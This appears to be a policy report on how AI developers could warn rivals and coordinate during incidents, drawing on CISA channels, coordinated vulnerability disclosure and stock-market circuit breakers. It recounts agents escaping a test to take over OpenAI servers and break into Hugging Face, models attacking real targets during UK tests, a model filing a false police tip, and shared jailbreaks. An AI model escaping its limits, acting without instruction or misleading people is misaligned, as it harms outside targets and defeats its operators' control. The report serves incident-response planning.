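The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian networks, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two practice exercises with government and industry. The playbook explains how to send information to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies. AI developers and companies that use AI can voluntarily report incidents or vulnerabilities, using the playbook's checklists of what to include. CISA can then analyse the report, alert other companies and help coordinate a response. Senders use Traffic Light Protocol labels to show how widely recipients may share the information.

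This is closer to live response than anything the Forum has described. CISA can act as a coordinator, so a company could warn its rivals without contacting them directly or knowing which of them are exposed. However, the playbook covers cybersecurity in the usual sense, where someone attacks a system or exploits a flaw in it. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that its own agents had taken over one of its servers is a less obvious case, and it was the first chance anyone had to send a warning.

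There is no public sign that OpenAI or Hugging Face used the playbook in July. Neither company names CISA among the outsiders it says it notified, although Hugging Face did contact law enforcement.

The agency's role has also become less certain. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, noted that the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyber information, was due to expire in December 2026. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA was missing from the new AI task force President Trump announced on 4 October. CISA is still active in the area, though, and co-wrote the government's guidance on incidents involving AI agents less than two weeks after the announcement.

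The AI information-sharing center is at an earlier stage. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Industries such as banking and electricity already have such centers, which collect threat reports from members and send out alerts. The AI center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it might help a water company or a hospital more than a rival AI developer.

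It appears not to have opened. Meserole did not include it when listing existing channels for Congress in June 2026, and advised policymakers to strengthen those channels instead of creating new ones. Others thought the existing channels were not enough. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) called for an AI threat fusion center, which usually means an office where analysts from several agencies combine what they know.

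### The White House's new channels

In mid-July 2026, within days of the end of the Hugging Face intrusion, the White House announced a coordination group of AI developers and providers of essential services. Members share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found, and coordinate their responses to avoid duplicating work, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the group included developers of open-source models, but did not name them. The group fulfils a June executive order, which also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury. The clearinghouse and the group seem to be the same thing under different names. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*,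 a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, lists the clearinghouse's tasks as coordinating the search for flaws, confirming them, and setting priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

The group could have filled a gap in the July response by warning other developers about the Artifactory flaw that let OpenAI's agents out, which is the kind of flaw the clearinghouse exists to handle. In the week before OpenAI named the product publicly, it could have sent the group a confidential notice advising other developers that ran Artifactory to restrict their own tests. OpenAI has not reported doing so, and the group was then only about a week old.

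The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced in October, has concentrated on reports from companies to the government. It told developers to report any incident involving their models at once and to repair the damage promptly (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It also warned the labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 15 October it gave Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, the job of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. It adopted its charter the same day, which started a 120-day period (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) that runs until mid-February 2027.

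The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It introduces the idea of a control incident, in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, so OpenAI's discovery of 5 July would probably have qualified, although it is an awkward fit for the CISA playbook. The guidance also covers near misses, and developers can send information about both to the three agencies. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, it is not a control incident, though the task force's broader process may still cover it.

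The last three of the guidance's ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. No practice is specifically about warning other developers. A competitor that runs the same test might count as an affected party, but a company in a hurry could easily take the phrase to mean only the victims.

The government could still act as a coordinator if three agencies received a report within hours, removed the company's name and sent the technical details to every other developer. Hoefer describes agencies receiving the information and the ways evaluators, standards bodies and insurers could use it over time, but does not describe agencies alerting rival companies. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of its May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. It listed incident information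 sharing and clearer coordination between model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

Incidents that came to light in autumn 2026 offer some evidence of how information reaches governments in practice. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In another case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A faster channel would have saved days at most, because nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

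Sometimes an outsider raises the alarm. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, and told the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce said that the agents' tactics resembled earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI, but did not confidently attribute the attempts. OpenAI then gave Canadian officials an initial briefing. The formal channels have no obvious place for an outside researcher who sees an attack but can only guess whose agents are behind it.

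The companies could also coordinate through a body they run themselves. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House has an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If the companies wanted, those standards could include rules on when members must warn each other.

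### The US and UK testing institutes

The US testing center is part of NIST. Many people still know it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers give it early access to their models under voluntary agreements. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies agreed to do this in May 2026. The center therefore has a working relationship with at least one important developer that the Forum does not reach.

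Meserole describes such relationships as bilateral, meaning that a developer talks to the center without its competitors. Smaller companies have even less access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported complaints from smaller labs in August that the White House was keeping its framework for evaluating models private, after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

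Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the UK's AI Security Institute had to respond to a live incident when Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real targets during its tests. Unlike any company, the institute therefore had direct evidence of similar misbehaviour by two competitors' models. A tester in that position could warn a third developer about the pattern without saying whose models were involved.

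Private testing firms could do the same if their contracts allowed it. Irregular ran nearly identical faulty tests for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it was better placed than either company to notice that the problem was in the test. But a tester can warn only about tests it knows of. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own network, and neither institute would have seen the alerts of 27 June and 5 July unless OpenAI had shared them.

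### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says the alliance will help fix and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted gaps in its membership, but the alliance grew quickly and had more than 120 organisations by 11 August, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

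The closest the alliance has to a response function is a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Hugging Face helped write the draft, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes its purpose as learning confidentially from incidents and near misses, and turning the lessons into practical guidance. Companies would share this information after an incident, but it could still help the next response, because investigators on both sides of a break-in would have better logs to compare. In July, Hugging Face had to recover much of its evidence from a machine that the agents had used.

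### The US–China incident channel

None of the company channels includes a Chinese developer, so American and Chinese companies would probably have to communicate through their governments during an incident that crosses between the two countries. Axios reported in September 2026 (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*) that, after a summit, the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Daws noted in October that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations had included the dialogue among the priorities for the White House's task force.

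Few details are public. A company would need to know which incidents qualify, who answers at the other end and whether either government would pass a warning on to its own developers. No one is known to have used the channel. The governments may want it mainly for incidents that could be mistaken for a deliberate attack by the other state, in which case reports of a jailbreak or a runaway test might never reach it. An American developer that found a Chinese competitor's agents on its servers could ask Washington to contact Beijing, but it would probably also email the competitor's security team without knowing whether anyone would read the message.

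## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software companies have decades of practice at warning competitors about flaws they share. They usually use coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected vendors privately, and the public hears about it later, on an agreed schedule. (A vendor here is whoever makes or maintains a product, even a free one.) When a flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator can help. One coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled tens of thousands of cases over about 30 years. It published the 2025 notice about jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models.

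Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told a Senate committee that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was "largely a solved problem" but that disclosure among many vendors was still unsolved (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

### From report to publication

CERT/CC handles a typical case like this:

1. Someone who has found a flaw reports it to CERT/CC and asks for help.
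2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its own staff are short of time.
3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and helps to notify other companies whose products contain the flaw.
4. The companies discuss the flaw in a private case room on VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform.
5. CERT/CC sets an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret.
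6. The vendor writes and tests a patch. If possible, the other affected companies get it privately before the public hears of the flaw.
7. CERT/CC shows the vendor and the reporter a draft of its public notice, typically one to two weeks ahead. On the agreed date they all publish.

Finding the affected companies can be the hardest part. Sometimes the flaw is in one component that many products contain, so the component's maker writes a fix and the other vendors install it. In other cases, many vendors have made the same mistake, and each has to write its own fix. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls this a horizontal supply chain and describes it as rare and especially complex. In one case, Android apps left encrypted connections open to interception, and CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 vulnerable apps and coordinated with thousands of vendors.

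The case room keeps these companies working from the same information. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, each vendor marks itself as affected, unaffected or unknown, and a company that hears about a case can ask to join. Everyone in the room can read every post, including those from before they joined, so companies that join late don't need a separate briefing. CERT/CC tells its users that they cannot send each other private messages on the platform, but they can write privately to the coordinators, so a company can still give CERT/CC information it wants to keep from its rivals.

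CERT/CC normally discloses a vulnerability 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a patch exists. This has been its default since October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a longer embargo if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and a shorter one if the threat is especially serious or there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw. CERT/CC considers 45 days already a tough deadline for a large organisation.

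Once attackers are exploiting a flaw, the embargo is "effectively moot", according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC tells everyone involved to be ready to end the embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have. Even a statement that the vendor is working on the problem can help the people who run the software decide what to do.

### Labels and guidelines for sharing

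Security teams also need to know how far they can pass on a warning. The usual answer is a set of labels from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them as follows:

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| RED | Nobody |
| AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know |
| AMBER | Colleagues, and clients of the recipient's security services, who need to know |
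| GREEN | Others in the same community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A RED warning could be too restrictive during an AI incident. A security engineer who received one from a rival developer would need permission before showing it to the colleagues running the hacking tests. AMBER+STRICT would usually fit better. GREEN is riskier than it looks because, unless the sender defines the community, recipients may share the warning with the whole cybersecurity community.

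The labels limit who may see the information, but not what a recipient may do with it. A competitor could respect an AMBER+STRICT label and still use the warning to plan its marketing. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses addresses this, so its members would need both the labels and the list.

FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers flaws that affect many vendors. It recommends that vendors set up relationships and contacts beforehand, communicate clearly, protect confidential information, limit how long users are exposed, respond quickly if a flaw becomes public early, and bring in a coordinator when needed.

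FIRST pays particular attention to peer vendors, which build the same kind of technology independently or depend on the same supplier. They may not know that they share a flaw, or one may keep quiet to gain a competitive advantage. Flaws can then go unfixed for years. One developer introduced a defence against a flaw in the internet's naming system in 1999, but many others adopted it only in 2008, after someone demonstrated a practical attack. FIRST also warns that one vendor's published fix can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products.

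If a flaw would be hard to keep secret, FIRST suggests announcing that it exists without explaining how to exploit it. In April 2016, the team behind the encryption software OpenSSL gave five days' notice of fixes for several serious flaws. The notice let users get their staff ready without helping attackers much.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the processors of almost every modern computer. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. Attackers could exploit this to read other programs' data, including passwords and encryption keys. The danger was greatest in the cloud, where customers share machines.

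Researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The chipmakers then decided who else should know, and the news spread slowly:

| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team |
| August | Microsoft and Apple |
| Late October | Some developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system |
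| End of November | Red Hat, a Linux company |
| Around Christmas | Developers of BSD, another family of operating systems |
| 3 January 2018 | The US government's response team, smaller cloud firms and the public |

Google's team had to wait even though Jann Horn, one of the discoverers, worked at Google. According to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), the chipmakers wrongly assumed that Horn had told the right colleagues. The mistake took 45 days to correct, as long as CERT/CC's default embargo. The date for Red Hat comes from its own security team, but conference slides from Kernel Recipes (2019) give September.

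Intel also kept the companies it informed separate from each other. The slides describe separate Intel teams for each vendor. eWeek (2018) reported that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman told a conference that Intel would not let the Linux companies talk to each other, so each produced a different solution. They got permission to work together only in the last week of December. Intel never told Oracle, and it left out the volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

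The chipmakers, the researchers and a few vendors took five months to meet in person, in early November. Cooperation between the larger companies improved after that meeting. Eric Doerr of Microsoft recalled that a Google engineer walked competitors through a fix he had invented. Matt Linton of Google said they had all been afraid to talk to one another until then.

The companies had planned to publish on 9 January. They moved the date to 3 January after outsiders worked out from the patches that something was wrong with the processors, SecurityWeek reported. One clue was that Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, had accepted changes that slowed the system down, which he normally resisted (Edge, 2018, *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*).

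The smaller cloud firms had no fixes ready. One of them, Divio, temporarily made its customers' websites read-only. Others set up a shared Slack channel to exchange what little they knew. The French company Scaleway began by contacting two competitors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. More than 25 smaller providers eventually took part, Digital Journal reported. Amazon, which had received advance notice, joined later.

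Many of the fixes were faulty. Intel's updates made some computers unstable, and a Microsoft update stopped some AMD machines from starting. Another Microsoft update, for older versions of Windows, let any user take full control of the machine. Manion blamed the technical difficulty and, in some cases, the lack of time to prepare. Companies that had known about the vulnerabilities for months also produced bad patches, so earlier notice would not have prevented every failure.

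The chipmakers did not involve CERT/CC before publication. Intel did not inform US-CERT, the government's response team, until 3 January, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Microsoft had a programme that gave governments five days' notice of such disclosures, but the flaws became public six days before the planned disclosure.

Even so, Manion judged the process reasonably successful, because competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks and should have told more vendors and governments. Kees Cook, a Google engineer, defended the embargo but not the choice of whom to notify. He argued that if the secret had come out in July, users would have waited months for any fix.

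I would expect an AI developer that discovered a flaw in its rivals' models to face the same temptation as Intel.

The coordinator of a disclosure would know the details first and could choose whom to tell. A company left out would be at a disadvantage with customers as well as attackers. Linux developers now have a standing channel for hardware flaws, with named officers and encrypted mailing lists, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*.

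### Log4Shell

Log4j is free software that records what a computer system is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a flaw, now known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text.

The engineer reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the volunteers who maintain Log4j. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government investigation, Apache considered an embargo impractical because so many people used the software. Apache worked on the fix in public and posted a test version on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security firm published a partly obscured picture of a working attack. Apache released the fix on 10 December, 16 days after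 the report. Under CERT/CC's default schedule, the embargo would have lasted until 8 January.

Someone had used the flaw as early as 1 December, but the company that noticed thought it looked like a test of the Alibaba engineer's example. The Board found no other use before 9 December. Attackers and researchers then moved quickly. One company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public, and five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

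Almost everyone who ran Log4j learned of the flaw late, because nobody had a list of its users. Many security teams first heard about the flaw on Twitter and then had to search their own systems for copies of Log4j. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. Researchers found four more flaws by the end of December, so teams that had just upgraded had to upgrade again.

Information moved much faster than repairs. CISA issued a statement on 10 December and set up Slack channels for companies and officials. Its industry partners sent it 17 threat analyses days before they published them. But on 17 December, CISA gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it had no reliable way to measure the total.

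Alibaba may have been penalized for following the normal practice of telling the vendor first. The South China Morning Post cited Chinese media reports that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud unit for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. The Board could not confirm any penalty, but worried that such cases would discourage researchers from telling vendors first. A Chinese AI developer that found a jailbreak affecting American models might hesitate to tell the companies that make them for the same reason.

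Work on the fix may have revealed the flaw, as it did with Spectre and Meltdown. The Chinese firm's post analysed Apache's test version, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the firm, or someone connected to it, had found the flaw in that version, but the Board could not verify this.

### How far the process fits AI

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can block a jailbreak for all its customers at once, whereas fixing Log4j mostly meant finding and upgrading millions of copies. Attackers cannot read the company's change as they could read Apache's code, although they can notice that a prompt has stopped working. However, blocking one wording may leave others that work just as well. Models with downloadable weights are harder to fix because the developer can release a safer version but cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

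The shared jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 notice are a horizontal case, because each developer has to make its own fix. One notice cannot show how common such jailbreaks are, but they are easy to check for. A developer can try the prompt on its own model within minutes, and a coordinator can try it on public services before deciding which companies to tell. A model's responses to the same prompt can vary, so a few failed attempts would not prove that the model was safe. A coordinator could not check models that a company uses only internally.

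Telling more companies about a jailbreak makes a leak more likely, and a leak could do harm at once because a jailbreak may be only a few paragraphs of text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. The source company could first send its rivals a description of the weakness and its severity, then give the full text only to the people who will test it. Sharing indicators such as host names is less risky because a leak would alert the attackers that someone has noticed them but wouldn't give anyone a new method of attack.

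It is also less clear who counts as an affected vendor. Rival developers whose models share a weakness fit FIRST's definition of peer vendors, and companies that build products on those models are further down the supply chain. But when OpenAI reported the flaw in its package server to JFrog, other AI developers running the same software were JFrog's users rather than vendors, and users are usually the last to hear under ordinary disclosure practice. CERT/CC can make exceptions for trusted organisations that could contribute to a solution, and a competitor with useful test logs might qualify.

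Agents that have escaped from a test fit the process even less well. CERT/CC advises vendors to treat a report of a security incident, such as data exposed on an open server, as an incident rather than a vulnerability. OpenAI could use coordinated disclosure to report the flaw its agents had exploited, but it needed another way to ask whether anyone had seen the agents.

The AI companies' own arrangements cover parts of this. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks each flaw that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software before the company reports it privately. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publication, but it may publish if the vendor agrees, if there is credible evidence of active exploitation, or if it needs to protect itself, its users or the public. The policy covers conventional software flaws and has no specific procedure for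 a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does cover jailbreaks, but a member would still need a coordinator to reach companies outside the Forum.

### Which parts work in hours

A company can label a warning and send it to known contacts within minutes. A coordinator can add rivals to an existing case room just as quickly, and each can report whether it is affected once it has checked. Competitors can also improvise a room after a secret becomes public, as the smaller cloud firms did on Slack, but those firms had to find each other first. CERT/CC warns that building these channels during a case is slow and prone to error.

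CERT/CC's intake may not be fast enough for an active incident. Its policy is to forward reports "as soon as practical", but it has to validate and accept a case first. To get an answer on a Saturday night, AI developers would need either a coordinator with staff on call or direct contacts at the other companies.

Writing a reliable patch, tracing every product that contains a flaw and agreeing on a public notice can each take weeks. The faulty Spectre and Meltdown updates show the danger of rushing a patch. During an attack, AI companies could start by blocking accounts, revoking credentials or stopping tests, and leave the slower work for later.

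CERT/CC's rule that exploitation ends an embargo also needs adjusting for AI. Publishing a software flaw helps the people who run the software, because they can disconnect it or restrict access while they wait for a patch. If a jailbreak affects only models that companies run on their own servers, publishing the details would help attackers much more than the public. Evidence of exploitation would then be a reason to tell every affected developer immediately, while keeping the jailbreak's text private until they have blocked it.

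## Circuit breakers in financial markets

Coordinated disclosure helps competitors warn each other, but it doesn't give them a way to stop an activity together. US stock exchanges have had circuit breakers for this since 1988. A circuit breaker is a rule fixed in advance that stops an activity for a set time once a measurement crosses a threshold. The exchanges compete for the same trades, yet when share prices fall far enough in a day, they all stop trading at once. With a similar rule, AI companies could all stop a dangerous kind of test without negotiating during an emergency.

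### How US exchanges halt the whole market

The measurement is the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The reference price is the index's closing value on the previous trading day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three levels:

| Fall from the previous close | Between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
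| 13% (Level 2) | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Closed for the rest of the day | Closed for the rest of the day |

Suppose the index closes at 5,000 on Monday. Tuesday's thresholds are then 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. If the index falls to 4,650 at 10:12 a.m., trading stops until at least 10:27. If the index then recovers and drops below 4,650 again, trading continues, because Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. If it reaches 4,350 at 1:40 p.m., trading stops for another 15 minutes, but if it gets there at 3:30 p.m., trading continues. If it reaches 4,000 at any time, the exchanges close until Wednesday.

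The thresholds are set in advance, so nobody has to judge during a fall whether it is serious enough to halt trading. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the index, calculates it in three separate data centres. When the index falls past a threshold, shared data feeds carry halt messages to the exchanges and brokers, and each exchange's own rules require it to stop trading.

People still talk to each other during a trading halt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, made the current rules permanent in an order titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The order describes how the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened a conference call before each of the four halts in March 2020. The NYSE also emailed a standing list of staff at other exchanges, clearing houses and regulators. Each call stayed open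 until every share was trading again.

Each share restarts through an auction on its main exchange, which collects orders and tries to match them at a single price. The 15-minute halt is a minimum. If an auction on either of the NYSE's two electronic sister exchanges produces no price within the permitted range, the exchange widens the range and tries again five minutes later. A share that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. waits for the closing auction. After a 20% fall, trading resumes at the usual time the next trading day.

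### Price bands for single shares

A single share can crash while the index barely moves, so exchanges also have breakers for individual shares. Exchanges introduced the first ones after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market plunged and rebounded within minutes and a few shares briefly traded for a cent. According to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*, the original rule required every exchange to stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes.

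That rule took effect only after somebody had traded at a bad price. The SEC later approved a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around the average price over the previous five minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the band extends 5% either side of that average for large companies' shares and certain funds, and 10% for the rest. The band doubles for many shares in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel.

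If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, the shares' main exchange declares a five-minute pause, and the other exchanges follow. Because the limits move with the average, the price can still fall a long way, but more slowly.

### What each crisis changed

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell by nearly 23%. The SEC approved the first market-wide circuit breakers a year later. They would halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12% at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 points (about 19%).

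Because the thresholds were fixed in points, they became smaller in percentage terms as share prices rose. By July 1996, a 250-point fall amounted to only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, and the market hit both on 27 October that year. Trading stopped for half an hour, and when it resumed, prices fell straight to the second threshold. Many in the industry thought that falls of 4.5% and 7% had not justified a halt, so the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

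These thresholds were too high to be triggered by the flash crash, in which the market fell 9%. An advisory committee recommended using the broader S&P 500 instead of the Dow, revising the thresholds and shortening the halts, according to one exchange's summary in the Federal Register (2011). The SEC approved today's thresholds in 2012.

On 24 August 2015, the single-share breakers themselves caused problems. Prices dropped sharply at the opening, and exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times that day. Trading in some of them resumed and then stopped again. The index fell by about 5%, too little to trigger the market-wide breaker. The exchanges later standardised how they reopen a share after a pause, a change that Pollackov welcomed in the trade outlet Markets Media. S&P also began to calculate the index from prices on all exchanges. It had previously used prices only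 from each share's main exchange, and because many shares were slow to open there that morning, the index partly reflected old prices.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

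The thresholds the US adopted in 2012 were not triggered until March 2020, when the market fell 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On the 16th, it did so one second after the opening. Each time, trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly, and all of them reopened within half an hour of the halt ending. Options markets were slightly slower, and exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades.

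The SEC then made the rules permanent and added requirements for testing and review. The largest firms must take part in a yearly test and report any halt message their systems could not process. After a halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis. They must also review any fall of more than 5%, even if it doesn't cause a halt.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A circuit breaker could cause the price fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theoretical model of it in 1994.

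Much of the evidence for the magnet effect comes from China, where each share has a daily limit on how far its price can rise or fall. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) used detailed order records to study shares at their lower limit. The volume of sell orders grew the longer a share went without normal trading, which the paper treats as confirmation of the effect. This evidence is indirect, because people who can't find a buyer will queue up whether or not they rushed to sell before the price hit the limit.

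By contrast, *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) concludes that price limits cooled trading down on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. It covers all ordinary shares on both exchanges from 2000 to 2011 and looks at trading just before a price reached its limit. However, after a share hit its lower limit, its price was more likely to keep falling the next day than to recover, so the limits may have only delayed some of the losses.

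Neither paper studies a market-wide halt. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee cited evidence from China that selling increased as the market approached a 7% threshold, and suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%. But China's 7% threshold closed the market for the day, while the first US threshold halts trading for 15 minutes, so traders in China had more reason to sell quickly before the halt.

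A working group of US exchanges and industry advisers studied the March 2020 halts and found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March, the index fell by 6.07% and then recovered without reaching 7%. On 16 March, it fell by 12.18% but did not reach 13%. After all four halts it fell further, to lows between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, which suggests that it was not heading for any particular threshold. This evidence covers only a few days, though, and no fall has ever triggered the US's 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day as China's did.

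It is also unclear whether halts calm a market. The working group compared trading after the four halts with trading in January 2020 and during the rest of that turbulent spring, and concluded that the halts had reduced volatility. The SEC was not convinced, because three of the halts came at or near the opening, which left little or no earlier trading to compare with, and volatility usually drops after the opening. It did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

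Earlier evidence doesn't favor circuit breakers either. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This doesn't show that breakers make crashes worse, because countries with volatile markets may be more likely to adopt strict ones. The paper also reports the more modest argument that breakers help by giving brokers time to reach their clients and get new instructions. Similarly, an AI company would want a halt so that it has time to find out what is happening without the damage growing.

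### Why exchanges have little trouble with antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to stop selling at the same time would normally raise antitrust concerns. Exchanges can agree to halt trading together because their regulator, the SEC, approves the rules first. Under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, an exchange files its proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and checks that it is consistent with the Act. One of the Act's aims is to foster cooperation among those who handle trades, but the SEC must also consider the rule's effect on competition. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply even to commission rates that exchange members had fixed together, because the SEC supervised those rates.

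The rule sets when the exchanges halt trading, and they all stop at once, so it would be hard for them to use a halt against a particular customer or a smaller rival.

Approval is slow, however. The NYSE asked to make its breakers permanent in July 2021 and received approval in March 2022, although the rules had been in place as a pilot for almost a decade and nobody had commented on the proposal. AI companies could not get this kind of approval during an incident. They also have no regulator that could give it, so a joint halt would have to comply with ordinary antitrust law.

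### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused alone

The closest thing to a circuit breaker in AI so far is a company deciding to stop its own work. OpenAI did this twice in 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well) on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Besides the break-in, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that its upcoming Astra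 model might be dangerously good at hacking.

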